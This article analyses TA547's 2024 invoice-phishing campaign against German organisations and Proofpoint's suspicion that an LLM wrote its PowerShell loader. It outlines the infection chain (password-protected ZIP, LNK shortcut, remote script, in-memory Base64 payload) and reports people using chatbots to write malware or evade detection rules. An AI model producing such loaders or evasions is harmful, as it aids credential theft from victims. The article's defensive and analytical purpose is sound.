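# The TA547 phishing campaign of March 2024 and its probably AI-written PowerShell script

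## The campaign, the group and the malware

In late March 2024 a criminal group emailed fake invoices to dozens of organisations in Germany, using the name of the retail company Metro. Opening the attachment and clicking on the file inside started a chain of commands that ended by running Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. Campaigns of this kind are routine, but this one drew attention because a script in the middle of the chain had a tidy explanatory note above each of its parts. In the *Security Brief* that made the campaign public, researchers at the security company Proofpoint wrote that they suspected a large language model (LLM) had produced the script. An LLM is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text and code on request. Proofpoint calls the group TA547, where "TA" stands for "threat actor".

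### From the invoice to the stealer

Proofpoint described the steps of the attack but mostly did not explain the reasons for them. Each step is common, so the reasons are not hard to infer.

The attack began with an email whose subject line was "Rechnung", German for "invoice", followed by a number. The sender's address combined that word with the name of Metro, a wholesaler that sells to other businesses. A bill from Metro would not look strange at many companies, and it gave recipients a reason to open the attachment.

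The attachment was a ZIP file, a compressed archive, that opened only with the password MAR26. The email gave recipients the password, which MyBroadband (2024), a South African news site, attributed to a wish to look legitimate. A password also prevents mail filters that do not have it from inspecting the files inside. The password looks like a date, and Proofpoint first saw the campaign's servers on 26 March.

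The archive contained an LNK file, which is a Windows shortcut. SC Media's *AI-generated code potentially used in new Rhadamanthys campaign* said it was disguised as an invoice. Shortcuts usually open a program or a folder, but whoever makes one can have it run almost any command. The attackers didn't need to find a flaw in Windows or in the victim's mail program, because the command ran when the recipient double-clicked the file.

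The command in this shortcut started PowerShell, which then ran a second script from a remote server. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows, so the attackers did not have to install anything at this stage. Because the second script was on a server, the attachment did not have to contain the stealer, and the group could replace or withdraw the script without sending new emails.

The second script, a loader, made the case known. Its only job was to unpack the main malware and start it. It contained the entire Rhadamanthys program as a long string in Base64, a standard way of writing binary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. A program encoded this way can be stored in a plain text file, where a scanner looking for executable files may miss it. Someone had also obfuscated the script, scrambling it to make it hard to read.

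When it ran, the script turned the text back into a program and loaded it into memory as an "assembly", the unit of compiled code in Microsoft's .NET platform. It then called the program's entry point, where execution begins. It never wrote Rhadamanthys to the disk, so antivirus software that checks files as they arrive there had no stealer file to check, and an investigator who examined the machine later would have found less. Behaviour-based detection, which spots malware by its actions, can still catch a stealer loaded this way when it gathers data and sends it to its operator.

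The extent of the damage is unknown. Proofpoint counted dozens of targeted organisations in various industries, but did not name them, report any losses or say whether anyone there had run the file. The campaign was small by the standards of malicious email. Proofpoint (2018) had reported a campaign that sent hundreds of thousands of messages to recipients in the United States on one day in September 2018. The company published its findings about TA547 on 10 April 2024, fifteen days after the first sighting, according to the dates in Redmond Magazine's *PowerShell Script Used in Phishing Attack May Be AI-Generated* (2024).

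### TA547

Proofpoint considers TA547 a financially motivated group and an initial access broker, meaning that it breaks into organisations and sells the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. If so, a victim whose passwords are taken by a stealer may later be attacked by whoever buys the access. There is no record of what the group did with any access it gained in Germany.

TA547 has been active since at least November 2017. Proofpoint's *DanaBot* (2018) listed eight kinds of malware besides DanaBot that the group had already sent out, including ZLoader, Gootkit, Ursnif and Panda Banker. Many of these were banking trojans, programs that steal logins for online bank accounts. The group often aimed a campaign at one country, and its targets already included Germany, along with Australia, the United Kingdom and Italy.

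TA547 was already using fake bills, zipped attack files and PowerShell in May 2018, six years before anyone suspected it of using an LLM. Two of its campaigns from that month resemble the Metro emails. In the first, the group sent Australians a fake road-toll statement. A link led to a Word document containing a macro (a small program) that used a PowerShell command to download the DanaBot malware. Later that month, the group sent links to zipped JavaScript files, under subject lines that included "Invoice from John Doe". In both campaigns, the server checked the visitor's location and served only computers in Australia.

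Over the years, TA547 mostly changed the malware it delivered and the type of file it used to start the infection. From 2023 the group usually delivered NetSupport RAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and occasionally the infostealers StealC or Lumma Stealer, which collect passwords, cookies and similar data and send them to their operator. In 2023 it favoured zipped JavaScript attachments, and in early March 2024 it switched to compressed LNK files. The Metro campaign followed within weeks and was the first in which Proofpoint saw the group use Rhadamanthys. Other recent targets were in Spain, Switzerland, Austria and the United States.

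The new malware was no one-off experiment. According to Proofpoint's *Operation Endgame Quakes Rhadamanthys* (2025), TA547 went on using it throughout 2024.

### Is TA547 "Scully Spider"?

Some press coverage gave the group a second name. SC Media's *Rhadamanthys infostealer deployed via AI-based PowerShell*, a summary of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, called it "TA547, also known as Scully Spider". Scully Spider is a name from CrowdStrike, another security company, which uses it for someone else. Its *Scully Spider* profile describes the criminal developer and operator of DanaBot. Malpedia's *SCULLY SPIDER*, an entry in a malware reference library hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also lists an operator of DanaBot and gives no TA547 alias.

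The mix-up probably dates from May 2018, when Proofpoint discovered DanaBot and saw only TA547 distributing it. People could easily have assumed that the group had also written the malware. But in its report, Proofpoint wrote that TA547 was known for buying banking trojans from other developers, and that some DanaBot samples in public collections carried campaign numbers it had not seen in the group's emails.

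Later findings are consistent with TA547 being a DanaBot customer. By October 2018 Proofpoint had found nine affiliate numbers in the malware's network traffic, with different target countries and delivery methods. Its researchers speculated that one actor ran the central servers and sold access to the rest. In January 2021 Proofpoint's *New Year, New Version of DanaBot* stated this as the company's belief. By then, 38 affiliate numbers had appeared in the third version of the malware alone. If so, TA547 was an early customer of the DanaBot operators, whom CrowdStrike calls Scully Spider.

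The distinction matters because DanaBot's operators are accused of much more serious things than sending false invoices. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 16 defendants over the malware. These charges remain allegations until a court decides. CrowdStrike reported that part of the DanaBot network had been used to attack the webmail server of Ukraine's defence ministry in March 2022, and that other parts had been used for espionage. A reader who merges the two names would blame the senders of the Metro emails for all of this, and Proofpoint's reports on TA547 give no grounds for doing so.

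The coverage contains at least one other mistake. Paganini (2024), in *TA547 targets German organizations with Rhadamanthys malware*, attributed the suspected AI-written script to the group's past campaigns, but Proofpoint had reported it in the March 2024 campaign.

### Rhadamanthys, a stealer for rent

TA547 did not write Rhadamanthys, which appeared on criminal forums in 2022, where a seller under the alias "kingcrete2022" offered it for rent. Recorded Future's *Rhadamanthys Stealer Adds Innovative AI Feature in Version 0.7.0* (2024) lists prices of $250 for 30 days and $550 for 90, or $300 and $750 for a "VIP" licence. By late 2025 Proofpoint put the usual cost at $300 to $500 a month. Under this arrangement, which criminals call malware-as-a-service, the developer maintains the product and customers run their own campaigns with it.

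For that money a customer could collect a victim's saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and details of the computer. Cookies keep a browser logged in to a website, so a thief who copies them can sometimes enter an account without the password. Extra modules recorded keystrokes or replaced text that the victim had copied. Brokers sell access to company systems, and Recorded Future pointed out that a login stolen from a personal account can provide it, because people reuse passwords and use work laptops for private business.

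SpyCloud's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys* explains that most malware of this type is designed not to run on computers in Russia and neighbouring countries. Rhadamanthys had no such restriction. At least one large Russian-language crime forum banned the seller for this, but the seller continued to do business through private messages.

Besides TA547, Proofpoint names four other groups it tracks that used Rhadamanthys, and it reports many campaigns with the malware that it could not attribute to anyone. Check Point Research's *CopyRh(ight)adamantys Campaign* (2024) adds Void Manticore, an Iranian actor operating in Israel and Albania. Finding Rhadamanthys on a computer is therefore weak evidence of who put it there. TA547 could buy the difficult engineering for a few hundred dollars but still needed a way to get the program onto a victim's machine and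 start it, so the suspected use of an LLM would have helped with the easier part of the work.

Rhadamanthys itself has a feature described as AI, which is easy to confuse with the script's probable AI origin. Version 0.7.0, released in late June 2024, could search the pictures on an infected computer for seed phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Some people keep theirs as a screenshot or a photo. The developer advertised the feature as AI, and Recorded Future also called it AI.

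Check Point Research analysed the component and found that it used the older kind of machine learning long common in text-recognition software, not a modern AI engine. The program read text from an image and compared the words with a standard list of 2,048 used to build such phrases. It reported a hit if it had processed at least twelve words and at least nine were on the list. It could handle only the most popular fonts, could not read handwriting and did poorly with text in mixed colours. The feature came out about three months after the Metro emails. It ran inside the malware and looked for things to steal, whereas any LLM involved in the campaign would have helped somebody write the script that delivered the malware.

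The rental business lasted until November 2025. On 13 November, Eurojust confirmed in *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) that police and prosecutors had taken down Rhadamanthys as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that cybercriminals rely on. The same action hit a remote-access tool called VenomRAT and a botnet, a network of infected computers. Across all three, the authorities took down 1,025 servers and seized 20 domain names. They also found login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets, which the thieves had not yet emptied. Eurojust announced one arrest, in Greece, of the main suspect behind VenomRAT, and none over Rhadamanthys.

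The seized data gave a first measure of how widely customers had used the stealer. The *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) from Shadowserver, a non-profit that passes such data on to network owners, counted about 92 million thefts of information between March and November 2025, from 567,215 internet addresses in 228 countries and territories. Some of the apparent victims were probably security researchers running the malware on purpose. The records begin a year after the Metro campaign, so they cannot supply the information about victims in Germany that Proofpoint left out.

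A month after the takedown, SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen data from criminal sources, saw almost no new infections. By then, the developer, or someone posing as the developer, had put a sales site back online with new contact details. Customers had reason to stay away because they had lost their data and the police alleged that the developer had been stealing their most valuable finds. Most customers seemed to be moving to Vidar, a rival infostealer.

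## What Proofpoint inferred from the script

Proofpoint's case for an AI author depends on the comments in the loader script. A comment is a note in code that the computer ignores, and in PowerShell it starts with a #. After unscrambling the script, the researchers found a comment above each component. Proofpoint described these comments as "grammatically correct and hyper specific".

The following harmless lines, invented for illustration, show the pattern:

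```
# Define the path to the folder that contains the holiday photos
$photoFolder = "C:\Photos"
# Count the files in the specified folder and display the total
(Get-ChildItem $photoFolder -File).Count
```

Each comment spells out what the line below it already shows. Someone writing the same two commands for their own use would more likely put "# count pics" or no comment at all.

Proofpoint linked the comments to an LLM through two general claims, that people, whether criminals or legitimate programmers, seldom comment this way and that LLMs typically do. The company concluded only that its researchers "suspect" an LLM produced the script, and added that such things are difficult to confirm.

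Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's director of threat research, explained the reasoning behind the first claim to BleepingComputer, which added it to Ilascu's article, *Malicious PowerShell script pushing malware looks AI-written*, after publication. Blackford said that developers write good code, but their comments are usually cryptic, or at least unclear and ungrammatical. But in this script, he said, "nearly every line of code" had a comment, and the grammar was "impeccable".

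Blackford also went further than the written report by giving a level of confidence. Ilascu wrote that the researchers had "high to medium confidence" that this kind of technology had generated the script, partly because they had run their own experiments in which LLMs wrote code. Proofpoint's report does not mention the experiments, so outsiders do not know which models the researchers tried, what they asked for or how many scripts they compared. Such experiments can support the claim that LLMs comment heavily but can't show that people don't.

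The strength of the argument depends on how much more often such comments appear in LLM-written scripts than in human-written ones (the likelihood ratio), and on what share of criminals' scripts came from LLMs at the time. In an invented example, 80 in 100 LLM-written scripts have comments like these and 4 in 100 human-written ones do, a ratio of 20. If one loader script in ten came from an LLM in March 2024, a script with such comments would have a 69% chance of being machine-written. If one in fifty did, the chance would be 29%. Proofpoint published no estimate of any of these quantities.

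### Do criminals really leave out comments?

Two studies of malware source code give some idea of how unusual the script was. The more recent one supports what Proofpoint said about criminals' code. In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) collected 658 leaked malware projects and 249 harmless open-source ones. Among the 463 malware projects in which they could measure comments, the median project had comments on 13% of its lines, against 26% to 29% in the three groups of harmless projects. The researchers suggest that attackers write few explanations because they do not want to help analysts, or rivals who might copy the code.

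The older study, *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018), found less of a contrast. It examined 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016 and found a median of about 11 lines of comment for every 100 lines of code, with no noticeable difference between the malware and nine well-known open-source programs.

Neither study closely matches the TA547 script. Both collections consist mostly of older languages such as C, C++ and assembly, and a short PowerShell script may be commented differently. The researchers also counted comments without judging their grammar or detail, the features Proofpoint found striking. The counts fit the claim about criminals fairly well but the claim about legitimate programmers less well, since comments make up a quarter or more of the lines in many ordinary projects.

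### Four ways the comments could have got there

Even if an LLM produced the comments, TA547 may not have used it. Redmond Magazine separated three possibilities that Proofpoint had put into one sentence: TA547 used an LLM to write the script, used one to rewrite an existing script, or took a script that someone else had made with one. Blackford's "high to medium confidence" was about how the script came about, so it does not help to choose between these possibilities.

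If TA547 asked an LLM to write the script from scratch, as many readers assumed, the group was using AI to produce attack code. That would reveal little about the group's skill, because a beginner or an expert could have made the same request. TA547 had used PowerShell in its attacks since at least 2018 and could probably have written the script without help.

Later work disagrees about how far an LLM can substitute for skill. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, told Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, that posing as someone with no prior knowledge and asking an AI model for malware usually produced malware that did not work. As an experienced developer, Hutchins found that AI made familiar work a little faster. Flores, Huq and colleagues likewise concluded, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, that finishing generated malicious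 code requires technical expertise. But the security company Arctic Wolf reported in its 2026 research that novices who previously could not build working malware were now producing early versions with advanced features. All of these findings concern later models, and most concern bigger jobs than a script that unpacks one program and starts it.

If an LLM rewrote the script, the group already had a version that did all or most of the job, which the LLM might have tidied, changed or explained. Proofpoint noted that LLMs can help criminals understand and reuse other people's attack methods. Someone who asks an LLM to explain a script may well get it back with a comment above every part, and in that case the comments would be left over from an attempt to learn. Both the group's contribution and the AI's would be modest, since the method of attack would have come from the older script.

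If TA547 copied the script, it may not have used AI. The Hacker News (2024) called this "the alternate hypothesis", and it is plausible partly because TA547 was already getting its malware from other people. Copying is also common among malware authors. Calleja and colleagues found 984 genuine cases of duplicated code across 115 projects in C and C++, some of them thousands of lines long. More recently, Digital Reviews reported that HP researchers had found several unrelated groups using the same intermediate scripts with different bait and final malware. The TA547 loader was an intermediate script of this kind. Finding the same file in another group's earlier attack would favour copying, but Proofpoint did not report whether it had looked for a match.

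A careful human could also have written the script, a fourth possibility that Proofpoint did not list. Some malware was heavily commented long before LLMs could write code. In the collection that Calleja and colleagues studied, W2KInstaller, from 2000, had almost as many lines of comment as of code, and OmegaRAT, from 2014, had about 139 lines of comment for every 100 lines of code. A person who writes scripts for customers or beginners has a reason to explain each step, and TA547 could have picked up such a script as easily as a machine-written one. These two programs were exceptional, though, so a human author seems less likely than the involvement of an LLM at some point in the script's history.

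### What the public evidence leaves out

Outsiders have little evidence to settle whether AI wrote the script. Proofpoint published a screenshot of the code and the web address that had served the script, but no hash, the digital fingerprint researchers use to find an identical file in a shared malware collection. There is no chat log of a request for the script, and no AI company's account record linking TA547 to such a request.

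Without such records, nobody can say which model was involved, if any. Proofpoint named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot only as examples of LLMs. In some later malware, Arctic Wolf found leftover citation marks of the kind the Chinese model DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web. Proofpoint described no comparable clue in TA547's script.

The request is also unknown. Somebody may have asked openly for malware, or for help with a small programming task without mentioning its purpose. Decoding text and loading a program are ordinary operations, so a model might have had no reason to refuse. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone got around a chatbot's safeguards.

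Proofpoint also did not measure whether the LLM saved any time. A screenshot of a finished script doesn't show how long it took to write, how many attempts failed or whether someone had to repair the result. TechRadar's *This new PowerShell malware looks like it was written by AI* nevertheless described the findings as evidence of how hackers might create malicious code "quickly and efficiently".

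### How much would it matter?

The script helped deliver the Rhadamanthys stealer, but Proofpoint's researchers did not see it alter the stealer itself. They wrote that the suspected AI content did not change what the malware could do or how well it worked, and that security tools defended against it in the same way as before.

Many of Proofpoint's tools use behaviour-based detection. They watch what a suspicious file does, either in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) or on a real computer. A script that unpacks and starts a stealer behaves the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it triggers the same detections. Proofpoint compared this to fraudulent emails, which its filters catch by characteristics that human-written and machine-written messages share.

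Proofpoint sells these defences and so has a commercial interest in saying they still work, but an academic study also supports its argument. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared LLM-written attack scripts with real ones. It reports that the generated code often differed considerably in its text from the real sample while still showing the intended malicious behaviour. A tool that monitors behaviour should therefore cope better than one that looks for familiar text.

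*Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware* (Paganini, 2026) describes an incident in June 2026 that had a similar outcome. The security company Huntress found an apparently AI-made script on a hacked Windows server. The intruder had used the script to map the victim's network. Because the file was new, no scanner could have recognised it from an earlier attack, but Huntress's monitoring system detected what it did.

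Other security companies, with the same commercial interest as Proofpoint, have checked larger numbers of files. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, whose products detected all 12 by the usual methods. One was a copy of Rhadamanthys from an attack that reportedly involved AI, though Unit 42 did not link it to TA547. The finding is limited because the team searched its customers' records for files it already knew about, so it would have missed any AI-made malware that nobody had identified.

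Of the 22,331 apparently AI-assisted files that Arctic Wolf examined, 39% had not been detected by any signature-based antivirus program when the company collected them. Such programs compare a file with known malware, so they can miss newly written code. The samples that Arctic Wolf ran in its laboratory still left visible traces of their activity. The research is somewhat circular, because Arctic Wolf identified AI-assisted files partly by their wordy, tutorial-style comments, the same kind of evidence that Proofpoint had used.

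Proofpoint's claim that the defence "remains the same" is sound for organisations that already detect malware by its behaviour. For those that rely on signatures, a large supply of freshly generated scripts could make things worse, even if each script is unremarkable. Blackford hinted at this in an interview for Dark Reading's *TA547 Uses an LLM-Generated Dropper to Infect German Orgs*. Blackford did not expect LLMs to write more sophisticated malware than people in the next few years, and was more interested in how criminals would use them to do more of what they already did. This was a forecast made in April 2024, and the German campaign could not test it. Two years later, in the podcast episode *AI as a Tool, Not a Replacement*, Proofpoint's researchers were still discussing whether AI-written malware changes defenders' work or mainly adds speed and scale.

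### From "suspect" to "AI-generated"

Proofpoint consistently expressed its doubts in public. Even the headline of its press release, *Threat actor TA547 uses suspected LLM-generated PowerShell script to target organisations* (2024), included the word "suspected". Some journalists were equally careful. Redmond Magazine wrote that the script "may be" AI-generated, and The Hacker News described AI generation as a possibility.

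Other outlets omitted the uncertainty, most often in the headline or opening lines. Dark Reading wrote that AI had "clearly" generated the code and that criminals were now using LLMs to write malware. Later in the article, it said the chatbot user might have been "whoever originally wrote the dropper", which would mean that TA547 had not used the chatbot itself. Digital Watch's *Cybercriminal group TA547 targets various German organisations using AI-generated code* stated as fact in its headline and the line below it that the group had used an LLM, but the body said only that TA547 "may have used" one. TechRadar wrote under its headline that the attackers "seem to offer proof" of hackers using generative AI.

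SC Media made a different slip, about what the AI was supposed to have made. It used the word "potentially" in one headline but began the article by saying that "AI-generated malware" may have spread Rhadamanthys. Readers could take that phrase to mean that an LLM had written the stealer, which criminals had been renting since 2022. SC Media did explain later in the article that the suspicion applied only to the script and that the stealer was unchanged.

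MyBroadband's *Suspected AI-generated PowerShell scripts used in cyberattack* (2024) kept the uncertainty about whether AI wrote the script, but reported that multiple German organisations had "become the victims" of the attack. Proofpoint had said only that the group targeted them.

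## Tests of whether style reveals a machine author

In April 2024, two news outlets ran small tests of Proofpoint's suspicion. BleepingComputer asked ChatGPT-4 for a similar PowerShell script and reported that the result looked like TA547's, including the comments and variable names. It took this as a further sign that AI had probably written the original. SC Media asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4), Copilot and the free version of Gemini for PowerShell scripts, and all three put detailed comments on each section of the code.

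SC Media also submitted the code from Proofpoint's screenshot to Copyleaks and GPTZero, two services that estimate whether an AI produced a text. Both rated the TA547 code mostly human-written and the three chatbots' scripts mostly AI-written.

### What the lookalike script shows

BleepingComputer's result shows that an LLM could have written the loader, but not that one did, because a human-written loader might have looked similar. A script like this has only a few steps, and programmers who name variables after their contents will often pick the same names. The test needed human-written loaders for comparison, and BleepingComputer reported none. Whoever wrote the prompt had presumably also seen the attackers' script, and may have described it in words that led ChatGPT towards the same result.

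LLMs also learned their coding style from people. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* that the training data mixes heavily documented tutorials with sparsely commented industrial code. Someone who learned PowerShell from tutorials, or pasted code from one, might explain every step for much the same reason that a chatbot does.

### Why the detectors' verdict counts for little

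SC Media's detector test is weak evidence against an AI author. It used one excerpt from one script, and nobody knew how accurate either service was on PowerShell. The three chatbot scripts were a sensible check but a very small sample, since a detector that misses half of all AI-written scripts would still catch all three one time in eight.

Researchers already had reasons to distrust AI detectors on code. *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023) described GPTZero's results on source code as "far from satisfactory" and suggested that its makers had not tuned it for code. In January 2024, three months before SC Media's test, Pan, Shin and colleagues reported in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* on a test of GPTZero and four other detectors on Python code. They took 5,069 programming problems with human-written solutions and had ChatGPT solve the same problems under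 13 conditions. They concluded that the detectors were poor at distinguishing ChatGPT's code from human code.

A "mostly human" rating would also fit a script that an LLM had only tidied and commented, since a person would still have written much of the code.

### Putting numbers on the comments

How often people write comments like TA547's matters as much as how many scripts come from LLMs. In another example with invented numbers, an analyst has 1,000 malicious scripts, 50 written by LLMs and 950 by people. Such comments appear in 60% of the LLM-written scripts and 2% of the human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of 30. That gives 30 scripts with these comments from LLMs and 19 from people, so a script picked at random from these 49 has about a 61% chance of being LLM-written.

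Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers:

| Share of all scripts written by LLMs | LLM-written scripts with such comments | Human-written scripts with such comments | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a commented script is LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| 20% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% |

The second row is a problem for Proofpoint because an experienced analyst could truthfully say that criminals "seldom" comment this way whether the real figure was 2% or 10%. An LLM would be the more likely author at 2%, but a person would be at 10%.

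In 2024 nobody had published a measurement of any of the three quantities for malicious PowerShell. Researchers could have measured the human rate by counting comments in attack scripts collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Asking chatbots for a few hundred scripts might not give the right LLM rate, because the rate that matters is for scripts as attackers use them, perhaps after editing. The share of scripts that LLMs wrote was the hardest to measure, because counting them requires a reliable way of recognising them.

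The same arithmetic gives a rough weight to SC Media's contrary result. Rahman and colleagues later ran GPTZero on Python code from people and from four LLMs. It recognised between 15% and 64% of the LLM-written samples, depending on the model and the size of the sample. It also flagged about 8% to 12% of the human code, calculated from their figures. On those numbers, a "human" verdict multiplies the odds of an LLM author by between 0.4 and 0.9, which would lower the 61% in the first row of the table to between 39% and 59%. The effect on PowerShell in April 2024 may have been different. Because GPTZero misses so much AI-written code, its verdict can't overturn a strong case, but it should still count in a case as uncertain as this one.

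### Do LLMs always comment heavily?

The work by Rahman and colleagues is also relevant to Proofpoint's claim that LLMs typically write such comments. The researchers took 14,485 functions and 11,913 classes (larger units that group functions and data) from open-source Python projects. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-OSS, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write code from the human authors' descriptions. For each model, they then trained one classifier for functions and another for classes, eight in all, to tell the model's code from the human originals.

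The ratio of comments to code was among the three most useful features in seven of the eight classifiers, though its importance varied greatly. Machine-written code did not always have more comments than human code, as it did in Proofpoint's description. GPT-3.5 wrote an average of 1.22 comment lines per function, compared with 9.57 in the human code.

The study's design probably explains much of that gap. The researchers chose only human functions that came with a written description, which counts as a comment, and they told the models not to explain the code. The result therefore doesn't refute Proofpoint's claim, which was about criminals' scripts. But it shows that heavy commenting depends on the model and the request, so a figure like the invented 60% could not hold for every chatbot.

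The classifiers' success also varied with the model that wrote the code. One measure is how often a classifier gives a random LLM-written sample a higher score than a random human-written one, where guessing would give 50%. For functions by GPT-3.5 the figure was 96%, but for the other three models it ranged from 68% to 83% across both sizes of sample. When the researchers stripped the comments from the LLM-written code, seven classifiers did as well as before or better, and one fell to the level of guessing. A classifier could improve if it had learned that a model comments less than people do, because code with no comments would look even more like that model's work.

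A detector for the TA547 script would need to suit the LLM involved, and nobody knows which one that was. It would also need training on short PowerShell scripts, with code that criminals wrote themselves as the human comparison.

### Telling one LLM from another

Two 2025 studies of code stylometry, which means inferring who or what wrote a piece of code from its style and structure, report much higher accuracy on a different task. Their classifiers take code known to be written by an LLM and identify which LLM wrote it.

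Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, had eight LLMs write 32,000 C programs. Their best classifier distinguished programs by GPT-4.1 from those by GPT-4o, a closely related OpenAI model, with 97.56% accuracy. With five models from different companies, its accuracy was 95.40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The programs all came from 300 task templates, so many of the test programs probably resembled ones the classifier had trained on. The classifier was still correct in a small check with new tasks.

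The classifiers were more accurate with comments but still worked without them. When the researchers removed the comments and retrained one of the simpler classifiers, its accuracy in distinguishing the five models fell from 92.65% to 85.45%. In one example that recalls the TA547 script, GPT-4o was asked for a program that prints one line of text, and it added a comment above the print command stating that the command prints the message. GPT-4.1 wrote almost the same program with no comments.

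Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, also tested whether a classifier could identify which LLM wrote a program, using 50,000 JavaScript programs from 20 LLMs. It was right 95.8% of the time among five GPT models and 86.0% among all 20. Accuracy fell to 90.0% and 83.6% when a tool had shortened the names in the code, and the researchers report nearly identical results for code without comments or formatting. They attribute this to deeper patterns in the code, such as how a program passes values from one part to another.

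Probably little of this would work on TA547's loader. The JavaScript programs were web services with many parts, while the loader only decoded a program and started it, which leaves few choices that could reveal deeper habits. Neither study tested PowerShell or, more importantly, included human-written code. A classifier trained this way can only choose among the LLMs in its training data, so it would attribute even a human-written script to one of them.

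Other researchers have built detectors that do separate human from machine code. Bisztray and colleagues cite two, with accuracies of about 84% and 96%. How often an "AI" verdict is right also depends on the share of scripts written by LLMs. If LLMs wrote 5% of the scripts and each detector mislabels human and LLM code at the same rate, an "AI" verdict would be right about 22% of the time from the weaker detector and about 56% from the stronger one.

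### Detecting vibe-coded malware

"Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork examined whether security tools can still catch malware when an AI keeps rewriting it. They did not try to establish whether a script came from an AI, although the title might suggest that they did.

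The researchers used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to make a Linux script that packed the contents of a folder and sent them to a server. They then had it write six more versions, each meant to get past detection rules that recognised the earlier ones. Each new version evaded the rules until Cursor updated them. When the researchers ran the scripts, they recorded the same three events for all seven versions: reading the folder, starting an archiving program and opening a network connection.

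The contrast is real, but the set-up somewhat exaggerates it. The rules that examined the code were very narrow, and the researchers acknowledge that a human analyst would probably have made them more general. The rules that monitored behaviour named the exact folder and server used in the experiment, which a defender would not normally know in advance.

The experiment covered one task on Linux, with no PowerShell and no human-written scripts for comparison. Its general lesson should still apply to TA547's loader, since a reworded script must still decode the stealer and start it. Its only evidence about authorship is an anecdote. Cursor's first script had a comment above each main step, much like TA547's, but the researchers expected a real attacker to remove such traces. If they are right, a lack of comments is weak evidence that a human wrote a script.

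### Does authorship matter to defenders?

Proofpoint had said that the defence was the same whether a person or a machine wrote the script. The most direct test of this claim for PowerShell is *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, the June 2026 study by researchers in Naples. They gave four LLMs written descriptions of real attack scripts, then ran each generated script and its real counterpart on identical isolated Windows machines. They used public detection rules to record suspicious events, such as a script changing system settings or contacting a server.

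The researchers measured the overlap between two scripts by dividing the number of rules both triggered by the number at least one triggered. If a real script triggers four rules, and the generated one triggers three of those and one other, they share three rules out of five, an overlap of 60%. Across 212 pairs, the best of the four LLMs reached a median overlap of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. For the other three LLMs, between 30.8% and 46.6% of scripts were exact matches.

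These percentages measure how much the rules triggered by each pair of scripts overlap, not how often security software would detect the scripts. The researchers switched off the machines' security software so that the scripts could run, and they did not test whether any product would have stopped them. If a real script and its AI-written counterpart both trigger the same single rule, their overlap is 100%, even if every antivirus program would have missed both. The 212 pairs also exclude cases in which the real script triggered no rule, which this kind of monitoring would miss.

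The experiment's design accounts for some of the similarity. The descriptions listed the real script's operations step by step, so an LLM that followed them would produce similar events. About half of the original 236 test samples were single-line commands, which leave less room for differences than full scripts.

Even so, the result supports Proofpoint's claim for scripts that do a familiar job, such as the loader in the German campaign. Defenders can't infer from the study what to expect if criminals use LLMs to devise attacks that have no human-written original.

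The researchers also checked the scripts' style with a Microsoft tool that warns about departures from good PowerShell practice. Depending on the LLM, 41.9% to 44.0% of the scripts generated by the full, uncompressed models drew no warnings, compared with 38.9% of the real malware. In this sample, a lack of warnings would be very weak evidence of an AI author, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. However, the tool checks general coding practice, not the kind of comments that caught Proofpoint's attention. The researchers had also adapted the LLMs to write malware, so an ordinary chatbot's code might be tidier.

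## Other campaigns and AI companies' records

Criminals were making tools with chatbots more than a year before the Metro emails. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks members of hacking forums were showing off code they had made with it. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes one member who posted a basic infostealer that searched a computer for 12 common file types and uploaded what it found.

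Another member, USDoD, posted an encryption script on 21 December 2022 and described it as their first ever. When someone commented that the style resembled OpenAI's code, USDoD agreed that OpenAI's tool had helped. Nobody has similarly confirmed the analysts' guess about the TA547 script. But Check Point Research found these tools in forum threads and did not report anyone using them against a victim.

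On 14 February 2024, about six weeks before the Metro campaign, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), all five had sought help with code. Most of the examples in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) are mundane. The Russian group wanted help handling files and selecting data. The Iranian group also looked for code that would evade detection. The model declined when one of the Chinese groups asked for code with a potentially malicious purpose. The companies closed the accounts and said they had seen no significant attack that used the models.

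### First in what sense?

In October 2024, a BleepingComputer article credited Proofpoint with reporting "the first signs of such activity" in April. The article, reposted by Digitpatrox as *OpenAI confirms threat actors use ChatGPT to write malware*, was referring to the use of mainstream AI tools to improve hacking operations. In that sense the claim is wrong, because Microsoft and OpenAI had reported such use two months before Proofpoint did. The article also called a new OpenAI report the "first official confirmation", although OpenAI had confirmed in February that hackers were using its models.

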